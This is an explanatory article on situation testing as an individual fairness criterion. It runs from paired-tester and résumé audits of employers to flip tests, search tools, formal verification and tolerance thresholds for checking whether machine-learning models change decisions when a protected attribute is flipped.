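# Situation testing as an individual fairness criterion: flipping a protected attribute within a tolerance

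## What is situation testing, and where does it come from?

Situation testing is a method for finding out whether a decision-maker treats comparable people alike when they differ only in a characteristic such as sex or race. Suppose a man and a woman apply to the same lender for the same loan, with the same salary, savings, job and record of paying bills on time. The lender approves the man and refuses the woman. Nothing in their files accounts for the difference, so the applicants' sex is an obvious possible explanation. A single pair proves little, because different loan officers may have handled the two files, or the lender may have tightened its rules between the two decisions. The result is much harder to attribute to chance when it recurs across many pairs.

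*Clear and convincing evidence* (Fix and Struyk, 1993) describes situation testing as a method in which two people who match on everything relevant, except the trait suspected of prompting discrimination, each apply for the same job, home, mortgage or credit card. The difference in how they are treated is the measure of discrimination.

Other ways of measuring discrimination have trouble isolating that difference. Employers and landlords have little reason to answer honestly when surveyed about their views of minorities. Records of past hiring show who got which job, but two workers who look the same in a researcher's data may look quite different to an employer, who knows more about them (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*). Researchers who create the applicants themselves have far more control over what the employer sees.

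### Tests with human pairs

Situation testing began with British sociologists. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace it to tests that Daniel published in 1968, in which matched actors sought jobs and homes in England. British researchers often call these "situation tests", and Americans usually call them "audit tests".

In a typical test of an employer, researchers pick two testers, one from the majority group and one from the minority, and match them on whatever should matter for the job, such as schooling, qualifications, experience and manner. They write a short CV for each role and rotate the CVs between the testers, so that a slightly better CV does not always help the same person. The testers train together until they give equivalent answers to the likely questions, then approach the employer perhaps half an hour to an hour apart.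 Someone else may take the job in between, so British teams testing for racial discrimination always sent the minority tester first. A job lost in the interval could then only make discrimination against the minority look smaller than it was. Each tester fills in a report form straight after the visit and politely declines any offer.

Civil rights groups use the same procedure to gather evidence against a particular firm. Alemu (2000), in *Testing to prove racial discrimination*, calls the two roles the "protected tester" and the "comparison tester". The testers write their reports without talking to each other, and only the coordinator judges whether they were treated differently. Alemu worked for a Hungarian legal defence bureau that in 1999 tested a firm which had turned away a Romani student looking for work distributing leaflets. The bureau sent two pairs of men, each with one Romani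 and one non-Romani tester. The firm hired both non-Romani men and neither Romani man. The two recruits handed their leaflets back, so the firm certainly had work available when the bureau sent a fifth tester, also Romani, but it turned him down by telephone. The bureau ran more than twenty further tests at discos, pubs and restaurants, and a Hungarian court has heard testers as witnesses.

In Washington, D.C., in 1989, teams ran 292 tests of taxis. Alemu reports that cabs failed to stop for Black testers in 20% of the tests and for white testers in 3%. Bendick (2007), in *Situation Testing for Employment Discrimination in the United States of America*, counted more than 30 American labour-market studies over about a decade, which typically found that 20% to 40% of employers discriminated. European equality bodies still use the method. Verhaegh (2024), in *Equinet Training Summary on Equality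 Bodies*, lists tests of rentals in Austria, of disabled people's access to public buildings in the Czech Republic, and of housing and jobs in Belgium.

Each pair yields one of four results, and people can disagree about how to read the totals. The economist James Heckman set out the figures from three American hiring audits in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998):

| City | Audits | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the white tester | Only the Black tester |
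|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 11.2% | 74.6% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Washington | 241 | 16.6% | 58.5% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Denver | 145 | 15.8% | 71.1% | 4.8% | 8.3% |

Heckman stressed that employers in Chicago and Denver treated the testers alike about 86% of the time, and he saw only a slight preference for white applicants. But in most of those cases of equal treatment, the employer hired neither tester, which reveals little about whom the employer would have preferred. In Washington, the same 241 employers made 86 offers to white testers and 54 to Black testers. The Denver results favoured Black testers, though one pair of testers accounted for ten of the twelve audits that did so.

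### What the employer sees and the researcher does not

That Denver pair illustrates the main objection to tests with live applicants. Employers there may have preferred Black applicants, or one tester may have been more likeable than his partner. Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that researchers could not show that their testers were equivalent in everything but race. They called this "the Achilles heel of the audit pair methodology" (quoted in Riach and Rich). Interviewers notice warmth, confidence and hesitation, and no researcher can match two people on all of these. The testers also know what the study is about. Some American programmes lectured them on discrimination during training, and a tester who expects a refusal may unintentionally behave in a way that invites one. The British sociologist Robin Ward had made a similar complaint in 1969.

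Riach and Rich accept part of this. They reply that the early British studies used professional actors because actors can keep their manner consistent, and that critics ought to say which unseen trait could explain a given result. For example, they ask why women would meet discrimination in expensive restaurants but not in cheap ones. Until someone names the trait, they consider the objection "not proven". That seems too generous to the method, because a researcher who claims that two people are equivalent has to show it, as Riach and Rich concede elsewhere in the survey.

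Replacing in-person testers with written applications deals with the problem more directly. In 1969 the British researchers Jowell and Prescott-Clarke began sending employers matched pairs of these applications, a design now known as a correspondence test. The researcher controls every word of the file, and differences in the testers' manner can't affect the result.

The best-known example is the experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisements received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a name common among African Americans, such as Lakisha Washington.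 They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and discarded names that did not suggest one.

Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A better résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding names, a rise small enough to be due to chance. The same résumés went out under both kinds of name, so differences between résumés cannot explain the gap. The experiment's designers list several limits. It measured callbacks rather than job offers, and some employers may not have noticed the race a name suggested. Names may also suggest social class, although those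 associated with less educated mothers did not draw noticeably fewer callbacks.

Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a scale large enough to study individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms, usually eight per job, in pairs with one distinctively white and one distinctively Black name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other details of the application. White-named applicants were therefore about 9% more likely to be contacted, compared with 50% in the earlier experiment. Part of the reason for the smaller ratio is that the large firms contacted nearly a quarter of all applicants, so a similar gap in percentage points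 is a smaller proportional difference.

The gap also varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so a test that looked only at the average would have found no sex discrimination.

### The part of the objection that survives on paper

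Written applications resolve the complaint about mismatched testers, but not everything in the 1993 critique. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains what remains. An employer typically interviews only applicants who seem good enough to meet a cut-off. The résumé shows only part of what makes a worker good. Call the worth of the visible part q, the worth of the hidden part u, and the cut-off c, so that an applicant is good enough when q + u reaches c. Now suppose u has the same average in two groups but varies more in one of them.

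In an illustration by Heckman, u is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other. The cut-off c is the same for everyone. If the researcher writes weak résumés, with q one unit below c, an applicant needs an unusually high u to qualify, and about 16% of the first group and 25% of the second do. If the researcher writes strong résumés, with q one unit above c, only an unusually low u disqualifies an applicant, and about 84% of the first group and 75% of the second qualify. An employer who knows the two spreads and interviews whoever seems likely enough to qualify will therefore favour one group or the other depending on how good the researcher made the résumés. By this reasoning, a test can indicate discrimination where an economist would find no prejudice, and can also miss prejudice that exists. Neumark proposes varying the quality of the résumés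 within the study and using employers' responses to estimate the two spreads. This assumes that a given qualification adds the same amount to an employer's estimate of a worker from either group.

This problem is serious if the test is meant to separate dislike of a group from guesses about its members. It matters less if the test is meant only to measure unequal treatment, whatever the motive, as Kline and colleagues set out to do. An employer who calls Emily and ignores Lakisha, when their résumés are equivalent, has responded to the name, whatever the reason. Situation testing is well suited to measuring this, though a result obtained with résumés of one quality may not hold for better or worse ones.

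### Three procedures under one name

Computer science researchers borrowed the term "situation testing", which now covers three different procedures. All three check whether a person receives the same treatment as a comparator, a real or constructed person who differs only in the characteristic at issue.

The procedure with paired testers, or with their written equivalents, sends invented applicants to a real decision-maker and collects the answers. The neighbourhood test uses records of decisions already made. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, find the people most similar to a given person, some inside the protected group and some outside it, and label the person as discriminated against if the two sets of neighbours fared significantly differently. The flip test applies to a predictive model,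 a program that has learned from past cases to make predictions about new ones. The test changes the protected characteristic in the model's input for each person in the test data, runs the model again and counts how often the outcome changes. *FairMask* (2021) calls this procedure "situation testing".

The procedures differ most in where the comparator comes from, which affects how close the match is. Human testers are as alike as training can make them. Neighbours in a database are alike only by some measure of distance, which, as *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes, someone has to define. In a flip test, the comparator is a copy of the same record with one entry changed, so everything else matches exactly. Differences in behaviour, such as one tester smiling more, can't affect the result of a flip test because the model receives only the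 record.

### The basic terms

A protected attribute, written a, is a characteristic such as sex, race or age on the basis of which the law or a norm forbids unequal treatment. Everything else the decision-maker or model receives about a person is written x. In the lending case, a is the applicant's sex, and x is the rest of the file, including salary and savings. The model computes a score s(x, a) between 0 and 1, and the decision is yes if the score reaches the cut-off. The test only makes sense where one outcome is better than another, as a loan is better than a refusal.

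Anyone running a flip test has to choose whether to compare the model's scores or its decisions, because the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the model scores a woman at 0.58 and a man with the same file at 0.62. With a cut-off of 0.60, he gets the loan and she does not. With a cut-off of 0.50, both get it, although her score is still lower. Comparing scores also requires a tolerance, written ε, which is the largest gap that still counts as equal treatment.

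Situation testing is an individual fairness criterion, meaning that it compares one person with another. *Fairify* (2022) gives a strict version, in which a model is fair if, for every possible input, changing only protected attributes leaves the prediction the same. Group fairness criteria instead compare outcomes across whole groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires that groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates.

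A lender can satisfy an individual fairness criterion and still do badly on a group one. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) uses the term "twin test" for the requirement that twins who differ only in gender receive identical predictions, and contrasts it with the old banking practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that did this passed the test because it refused white and non-white residents of the same street alike, but the neighbourhoods it refused were home to far more non-white people than average.

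## How is the test run on a model by flipping a protected attribute?

In its strict form, the flip test allows no difference at all between the two versions of a person. Take a protected attribute with two values, coded 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. A model passes on scores if, for every x,

s(x, 0) = s(x, 1).

Now write d(x, a) for the decision. The model passes on decisions if, for every x,

d(x, 0) = d(x, 1).

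A model that passes the test on scores also passes it on decisions, but not necessarily the other way around. Software researchers mostly test decisions. Tests on scores usually allow a tolerance, since a model that uses the attribute at all will rarely give exactly equal scores.

The definition is demanding because it must hold for every x. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, distinguish local from global fairness. A model is locally fair for one person if changing the protected attribute a leaves that person's outcome the same. It is globally fair if this holds for every input the format allows, including combinations of age, job and savings that no applicant has ever had. Running the test on a thousand applicants therefore shows only whether the model is locally fair for each of them. One violating pair refutes global fairness, but confirming it takes either a check of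 every possible input or a mathematical proof.

### The procedure

The basic test requires only the ability to run the model. The tester changes the protected attribute in each test record, runs the model again and counts the decisions that change. The flip rate is that count divided by the number of people.

When the protected attribute has more than two values, the tester also needs a rule for counting violations. If the data record five categories of race, each person has four alternative versions, and the decision may change for some but not others. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, count a person as a violation if any alternative version gets a different decision. They apply the same rule to combinations of attributes. With five categories of race and two of sex, each person has nine alternative versions, some of which differ from the original in both race and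 sex.

Under this rule, adding an attribute to the test can never lower the rate, because every violation found earlier still counts. A pair of records that differ only in race, for example, is still compared when sex may differ too. But adding an attribute can raise the rate a great deal. Galhotra and colleagues tested a decision tree designed to avoid discriminating by sex. It was trained on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Changing sex alone altered the prediction for 11.2% of possible people, and changing race alone altered it for 36.6%. When either or both could change, the figure was 52.5%, and adding marital status raised it to 77.2%. Another model trained on the same data changed its prediction for only 0.05% of people when race alone changed, but for 98.1% when race and country of birth could both change.

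Part of such a rise comes from the counting rule, because a person with more alternative versions has more chances of getting a different decision. Country of birth takes many values, so a rate for race and country together is not comparable with a rate for sex. Reporting each change of value separately, such as from one racial category to another, avoids this problem but makes the table longer.

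### Five applicants

Suppose a lender's model has a cut-off of 0.50, and a tester runs it twice on each of five applicants, once with the sex entry set to man and once set to woman.

| Applicant | Score as a man | Score as a woman | Gap | Decision as a man | Decision as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 | yes | **no** |
| C | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 | yes | yes |
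| D | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 | no | no |
| E | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.09 | yes | **no** |

The decision changes for B and E, so the flip rate is 2 in 5, or 40%. The gaps add up to 0.27, so the mean gap is 0.054. The model fails the strict test on both decisions and scores.

Applicant C has the largest gap of the five and gets the loan either way. B has a gap of only 0.03 but loses the loan, because B's two scores lie on either side of 0.50. The flip rate therefore depends on the cut-off as well as on the model. If the lender raised the cut-off to 0.65, only C's decision would change, and the flip rate would fall to 20%. At 0.75 it would be zero, because A would get the loan in both versions and nobody else would in either. Changing the cut-off would not affect the scores or the mean gap of 0.054. A flip rate of zero may mean only that the lender has few applicants near its cut-off.

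Neither the flip rate nor the mean gap shows which sex the model favours. In this example every applicant scores higher as a man, but a model that favoured men in some cases and women in others could have the same values for both. To tell these apart, the tester has to count the changes in each direction separately. The mean can also hide a few very large gaps. For models that predict a number, such as a salary, the survey *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that searches for the largest gap between two versions of any one person. Among the five applicants, the largest gap is C's 0.11.

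### Running the test on real people

The simplest source of inputs is a set of records that the model's developers kept out of training. *FairMask* reports flip rates for a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on several datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. Its designers trained the model on 80% of each dataset, tested it on the remaining 20%, repeated this 20 times with different random splits and took the median. These are the rates before any attempt at repair:

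| Dataset | Prediction | Attribute flipped | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | income above $50,000 | sex | 20% |
| Adult Census | income above $50,000 | race | 9% |
| COMPAS | defendant will reoffend | sex | 28% |
| COMPAS | defendant will reoffend | race | 24% |
| German Credit | good or bad credit | sex | 14% |
| Bank Marketing | customer will open a term deposit | age | 31% |
| Heart Health | heart disease | age | 7% |

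These rates are high. More than a quarter of the defendants in the COMPAS data would have received a different prediction if their record had listed the other sex. The Heart Health figures are less reliable because the dataset has only 297 patients. Each test set has about 59, and 7% of them is about four people. It is also debatable whether every row of the table shows unfairness, since age is clearly relevant to heart disease.

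In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) ran the test on a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of attributes into a probability. They trained it on the German Credit data, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 attributes, including the purpose of the loan, savings and housing. For each applicant in the test set, they created an otherwise identical applicant of the opposite sex. The prediction changed for 8.8% of married or divorced applicants, compared with 14% for the random forest on the same dataset. The two figures are not cleanly comparable because the researchers prepared the data differently, but any flip rate describes a particular model rather than the data it was trained on.

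Changing only a person's sex is also sometimes ambiguous in the German records, which store sex and marital status in a single entry. Married and divorced men have separate categories, but married and divorced women share one, so a woman in that category has two possible male counterparts. In the model that Verma and Rubin trained, her category has a weight of −0.08, a married man's has −0.04 and a divorced man's has −0.14. She would score slightly higher as a married man and slightly lower as a divorced one. The result therefore depends partly on which counterpart the tester picks, and readers can't take that into account unless the tester reports the choice.

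Verma and Rubin then retrained the model without sex as an input, repeated the test and found that no predictions changed. They took this as evidence that no other attribute was acting as a proxy for sex. This conclusion does not follow, because a model that never receives a person's sex must give the same prediction for two records that differ only in sex, even if it relies heavily on a proxy.

A big advantage of using real records is that common kinds of applicant count for more than rare ones, in roughly the proportions the lender will meet. If the test data resemble future applicants, the flip rate estimates how many of those applicants would receive a different decision if their protected attribute were flipped. But the two groups can easily differ; the Adult Census data, for example, date from 1994. A modest test set will also contain few or no people of unusual kinds, so a model may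 treat such people badly without affecting the flip rate.

### Generating people to test

To look beyond the available records, researchers generate the inputs. Themis, which Galhotra and colleagues published in 2017, was the first tool to do this automatically. The user supplies the program to test and a description of valid inputs that lists the values each attribute can take. Numbers such as age first have to be grouped into bands, for instance under 40 and over 40. Software testers normally need to know the right answer to each test, but here they only compare the model's two outputs.

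Themis estimates what its designers call the causal discrimination score. This is the share of all possible inputs for which some other input, differing only in the chosen attributes, gets a different decision. In other words, it is a flip rate over every person who could be described, not over a sample of people who exist. Themis estimates it as follows:

1. Draw a person at random, with every possible combination of values equally likely, and run the model.
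2. Run the model on that person's alternative versions, stopping as soon as one of them gets a different decision.
3. Update p, the share of people so far for whom a different decision turned up.
4. Once the number of people drawn so far, r, has passed a set minimum, calculate the margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), where z depends on how much confidence the user wants. Stop once this is smaller than the margin the user chose.

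The formula does not include the size of the input space. For 99% confidence, z is about 2.58. Since p(1 − p) is at most a quarter, about 660 random people are always enough for a margin of five percentage points, whether the format allows a thousand different people or a quadrillion. The method therefore needs little computation, and it also works on a model whose inner workings are secret.

The guarantee covers only the rate of violations, so it can't show that there are none. If flipping the attribute changes no sampled person's decision, p and the calculated margin are both zero, but the true rate may not be. After 600 people without a violation, a true rate of up to about 0.5% is still plausible at 95% confidence. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) works with datasets whose formats allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion distinct records. Even in the smallest, 0.5% is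 46,000 records. A fast model could be run on all 9.2 million, but at a million records a second, covering the largest would take about 130 years.

Themis can also search for every set of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold the user chooses, such as 75%. Adding an attribute never lowers the score, so once a set exceeds the threshold, Themis does not need to test any larger set that contains it. In experiments by Galhotra and colleagues, this shortcut reduced the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average. A few very large reductions raised that average, and the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to them, was 26.

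### Searching where violations are likely

Random sampling is a slow way to find violations when they are rare, and developers need examples of them to repair a model, so most later tools steer the search. Many of the tools in a survey of 100 fairness testing papers by Chen and colleagues work in two phases, a pattern that Aequitas introduced in 2018. Aequitas first samples inputs at random until it finds some violations. It then makes small changes to those people's other attributes, such as income or job, to find more violations nearby. The reasoning is that a model usually treats similar people similarly, so if one person's decision depends on sex, the decisions for similar people are likely to depend on it too.

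Later tools mostly changed the search method. ADF, from 2020, works on neural networks, models built from layers of simple connected units called neurons. It uses the network's gradients, which show how a small change in each input would change the output, to move a person's score towards the cut-off. This works because a decision can change only if the two scores lie on opposite sides of the cut-off, as applicants B and E show. ExpGA, from 2022, first picks promising starting points by estimating which attributes drive the model's predictions. It then generates new test cases from them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful candidates. NeuronFair, also from 2022, finds the neurons that respond most differently when the protected attribute changes and searches for people who increase that difference. ADF and NeuronFair need access to the network's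 internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

The older tools are still in use. *Fairness Invariants* (2026), for example, uses Themis and ExpGA to find violations in models learned from data. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* gives the usual aim, which is to find as many different people as possible for whom the model violates the criterion.

That aim limits what the results can show. A tool that found 10,000 violations may have searched for longer than one that found 1,000, or searched a part of the input space where violations are more common, and neither total is a flip rate. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) makes the related criticism that such methods typically report that violations exist without measuring how far outcomes differ between groups. This hardly matters to a developer looking for faults, but it makes the totals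 close to useless for a regulator comparing two lenders unless the search was random and the same for both.

Generated inputs also include people who could not exist. A generator that picks each attribute separately will eventually produce a 19-year-old with a doctorate and 30 years of work experience. The proportions are wrong even when each person is possible, because a uniform draw produces as many 85-year-olds as 35-year-olds. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that attributes such as age and education are correlated, and that changing some without others can create unrealistic inputs. Their tool can instead use a description of the population supplied by the user, but the result then has no margin of error, because its accuracy depends on that description.

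They also warn that restricting a test to realistic inputs can hide discrimination. This is a fair point if the aim is to find out whether the model uses the protected attribute at all. A different decision for an impossible person proves that it does, and the same behaviour may affect real people whom the developers did not think to include. But it is a poor argument for reporting the share of generated people whose decision changes as a measure of harm, because that share can include people who could not exist and whom the model therefore cannot harm.

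Some newer tools try to generate more plausible records of people. LIMI (2023) trains a second neural network to imitate the original data, then searches for violations among the records this network can produce. *Fairness Invariants* also updates entries that depend on the protected attribute when it makes the flipped copy, which drops the rule that nothing else may change.

### Proving that no violating pair exists

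However many people a tester samples, the next one might be a violation. Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof. *Fairify* showed how to do this for neural networks that have already been trained. The method uses a solver, a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. The conditions describe a violation, using two copies of the same network:

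- every entry in both records lies within its permitted range, for example 1 to 100 working hours a week;
- the two records agree on every attribute that is not protected;
- they differ in the protected attribute;
- one copy of the network outputs yes and the other outputs no.

If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, they form a violating pair that the developer can examine. If it proves that no such values exist, the network passes the strict test on decisions for every permitted input. If it runs out of time, it remains unknown whether a violating pair exists.

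The usual difficulty is that the solver runs out of time. Each neuron in these networks outputs zero if the sum of its inputs is negative, and otherwise outputs the sum. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, so each additional neuron can double the work. *Fairify* reports tests on 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons, trained on the Bank Marketing, German Credit and Adult Census data. Given up to 30 hours for each network, the solver alone could decide only one.

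To make the problem smaller, the tool splits the input space into regions, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Within a small region, many neurons always output zero, and the tool can delete them without changing any decisions there. In one region of the Adult Census problem, this removed 86% of the network, and the solver found a violating pair in about 21 seconds. The two people were alike in everything but race, and both were 89 years old and worked 59 hours a week. Each value is within its permitted range, but probably few people in the census fit this description. Formal verification can produce implausible people, as random generation can, because the ranges apply to each attribute separately. A user can narrow the ranges, but has to know in advance which people to leave out.

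If the solver still has not reached an answer after 100 seconds, the tool also deletes neurons that stayed at zero in 1,000 simulated runs, though they might not stay at zero for every input. A proof obtained this way applies to the reduced network and not necessarily to the original, so the designers suggest deploying the reduced network instead.

With these shortcuts and a limit of half an hour per network, *Fairify* found violations in 19 of the 25 networks and could not decide the other six. With twice the time and smaller regions, it found violations in three more and left three undecided. In the first round, it needed only one violating pair to reach a verdict, so it could decide a network without examining the whole input space. For the Adult Census networks, it covered less than 5% of the regions in half an hour, and usually less than 1%.

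Every decided network failed, which is unsurprising. A network that receives a person's race will normally give it at least a little weight, and some possible people are likely to be close enough to the cut-off for that weight to change the decision. The strict global test therefore gives very different models the same failing result. One German Credit network with 24 neurons had violations in two of 201 regions, and the solver proved that the other 199 had none. Another, with 23 neurons, had violations in 195 of the 201. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) similarly criticises this kind of verification for offering no way to tell which violations matter most.

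### Measuring how much of the input space passes

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates what proportion of the input space provably passes the test. It illustrates the method with a small network that decides whom to hire using interview score (1 to 5), sex, and years of experience (0 to 5). This gives 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs that differ only in sex. A tester could run all 30 pairs, but the method also works when there are too many to run.

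The method takes a whole range of applicants, rather than one at a time, and calculates the lowest and highest output the network could produce for that range, once for women and once for men. If every output is a yes for both sexes, or a no for both, all the pairs in the range pass. If one sex always gets a yes and the other always gets a no, they all fail. Otherwise, the method splits the range and checks each part. In the example, the full range gives neither result, so the method splits it by interview score. This shows that all pairs with a 4 or a 5 pass, which is 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. A further split shows that the six pairs with a 3, another 20%, also pass. The remaining 12 pairs include at least one violation: with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, a woman gets the job and a man does not.

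The result is a guaranteed minimum, such as "at least 60% of possible applicants pass". Kim and colleagues report that FairQuant often finished within seconds on networks trained with four common datasets. The older tool often ran for 30 minutes and certified little or nothing, and it certified only networks of up to about 100 neurons. It had found violations in much larger networks, but finding one violating pair is far easier than ruling out all of them. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes FairQuant as improving on the earlier tool in both scale and precision.

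The percentage is easy to misread because it gives every possible combination of attributes the same weight, however rare. If most real applicants had interview scores of 1 or 2, a network with 60% of its input space certified could still treat many of them differently by sex. A developer who wants to know how many people are affected also needs the flip rate on real data.

Proofs of this kind also require knowing all the network's weights. For models that users can run but not inspect, Chen and colleagues describe tools that train a simpler, transparent model to imitate the original and then give that model to a solver. If the solver finds a violating pair, the tester must run the original on both members to confirm the violation. A proof that the imitation has no violations does not guarantee that the original has none.

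### Certifying one person at a time

Fairness can also be proved for a single decision. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, do this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict the most common outcome among the K people in the training data who are most similar to the new person. Changing a person's sex can change which training records are closest, and therefore the prediction.

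Running a nearest-neighbour model twice, once for each sex, would show whether one person's prediction changes. Li and colleagues also assume that past prejudice has put the wrong outcome on some unknown training records, up to 50 in the largest datasets. A person passes only if the prediction would be the same for either sex, whichever records were wrong. There are too many possible corrections to try them all, so the method determines which records could be among the nearest neighbours and whether corrections could change their majority outcome. It returns either "certified" or "unknown".

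Across six datasets, with between 52 and 48,842 records, the method certified between 33% and 73% of the people tested, in less than five seconds each. It missed some people who passed. On a dataset of 649 students, small enough to try every possibility, 58.5% passed and the method certified 44.6%. The protected attribute's effect on the certified share varied by dataset. In the German Credit data, the possibility of wrong records alone limited the share to 48%, and also requiring the same prediction for both sexes lowered it only to 44%. In the COMPAS data, adding the requirement that the prediction be the same for every race lowered the share from 95% to 62.4%, so the protected attribute accounted for most of the people the method could not certify.

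## What does the tolerance epsilon allow, and how is it chosen?

A model that moves a woman's score by 0.0003 fails the strict flip test just as surely as one that moves it by 0.30. A tolerance separates the two. With a tolerance of ε, the model passes for a given person if

|s(x, 0) − s(x, 1)| ≤ ε,

and it passes as a whole if this holds for every x. Setting ε to zero restores the strict test on scores.

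For the five loan applicants, the score gaps were 0.02 for A, 0.03 for B, 0.11 for C, 0.02 for D and 0.09 for E. C and E fail at a tolerance of 0.05, only C fails at 0.10, and nobody fails at 0.12. But at the lender's cut-off of 0.50, flipping the sex entry changes the loan decision for B and E. So at a tolerance of 0.05, B passes despite losing the loan when the entry is flipped, and C fails despite getting the loan either way. B matters more to someone who wants to know who loses a loan today, while C matters more if the lender may move its cut-off or use the score for something else, such as setting an interest rate.

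A tolerance limits the flip rate indirectly. Flipping the attribute changes a decision only if the two scores lie on either side of the cut-off, so when they are at most ε apart, both must be within ε of the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.50 and every applicant passes the test at ε = 0.05, flipping the attribute can change the decision only for applicants who score between 0.45 and 0.55. If 8% of applicants score in that band, the flip rate is at most 8%.

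### Four quantities that share a name

Researchers use ε, or the word "threshold", for several quantities, so tolerances from different papers may not be comparable. In *Fairify*, ε limits how much two people can differ in the other attributes, x, and still have to get the same decision. The developer sets it separately for each attribute. For example, if race is the protected attribute and ε for age is five years, the tool looks for two people of different races who are up to five years apart in age and otherwise alike but get different decisions. Li and colleagues define ε in the same way, and setting it to 0 gives the strict flip test on decisions. Raising this ε makes the test harder to pass, because more pairs of people have to get the same decision, whereas raising the tolerance on scores makes the flip test easier to pass.

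Even a small permitted difference in x severely restricts the model if the requirement covers every possible input. Suppose that any man and woman within five years of each other must get the same decision. A woman of 25 must then get the same decision as a man of 30, who must get the same decision as a woman of 35, and so on up to the oldest applicant. The model therefore can't use age at all. If the developer allows a difference of at least one step in every attribute, the model must give everyone the same decision. This problem doesn't arise for a tester who checks one person at a time and accepts that some people will fail the test, as Li and colleagues do.

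In tests on records of past decisions, the neighbourhood threshold t limits the difference between the refusal rates of two groups of neighbours. A t of 0.05 allows up to five more refusals per hundred neighbours in one group than in the other, whereas an ε of 0.05 allows one person's score to change by up to 0.05 when the protected attribute is flipped.

Some definitions also let a certain share of people fail. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, keep this share, α, separate from the permitted gap, γ. They draw two people at random and require that

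Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α,

where h is the model's score and d is the distance between the two people, a measure of how different they are for the task at hand. In a flip test, the equivalent of α would be the share of people whose gap may exceed ε. The five applicants would pass at ε = 0.05 only if that share were at least 40%.

Rothblum and Yona allow some failures because a model can treat every pair in its training data fairly and still treat new people unfairly. They acknowledge that this leaves individuals and small groups unprotected. If a model may treat 1% of people unfairly, and a minority makes up 1% of applicants, the model could treat every member of that minority unfairly and still pass.

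The average gap gives an upper bound on the share of people with large gaps. If the average is δ, at most a fraction δ/τ of people can have a gap of τ or more. *SenSeI* (2020) uses an inequality of this kind. The five applicants have an average gap of 0.054, so at most 54% of them can have a gap of 0.10 or more. The actual share is 20%, because only applicant C has a gap that large.

| What the number limits | Common symbols | Effect of raising it |
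|---|---|---|
| Gap between two people's outputs, or between two versions of one person | ε, ε′, δ, γ, τ | easier to pass |
| Difference in x between people who must be treated alike | ε | harder to pass |
| Difference in refusal rates between two sets of neighbours | t | easier to pass |
| Share of people or pairs that may fail | α | easier to pass |

### How the flip test fits into individual fairness

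The flip test is one case of a broader principle, that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the principle its standard mathematical form. They assume a distance d(p, q) between any two people p and q, and a model M that assigns each person a probability of each outcome. The model is fair if, for every pair,

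D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ d(p, q),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. When the only outcomes are yes and no, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

Dwork and colleagues treat the model's scores as chances in a lottery. B would get the loan 52% of the time as a man and 49% of the time as a woman, so the difference in treatment would be as small as the difference in scores. If a lender instead uses a cut-off that falls between those scores, one version of B gets the loan and the other is refused. A tolerance on scores and a count of changed decisions therefore identify different people when the lender uses a cut-off.

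The flip test compares p = (x, 0) with q = (x, 1). If the distance ignores sex, the distance between p and q is zero, so the Lipschitz condition requires equal scores, as the strict flip test does. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) accordingly describes the principle of Dwork and colleagues as a generalisation of "causal discrimination", its name for the flip test.

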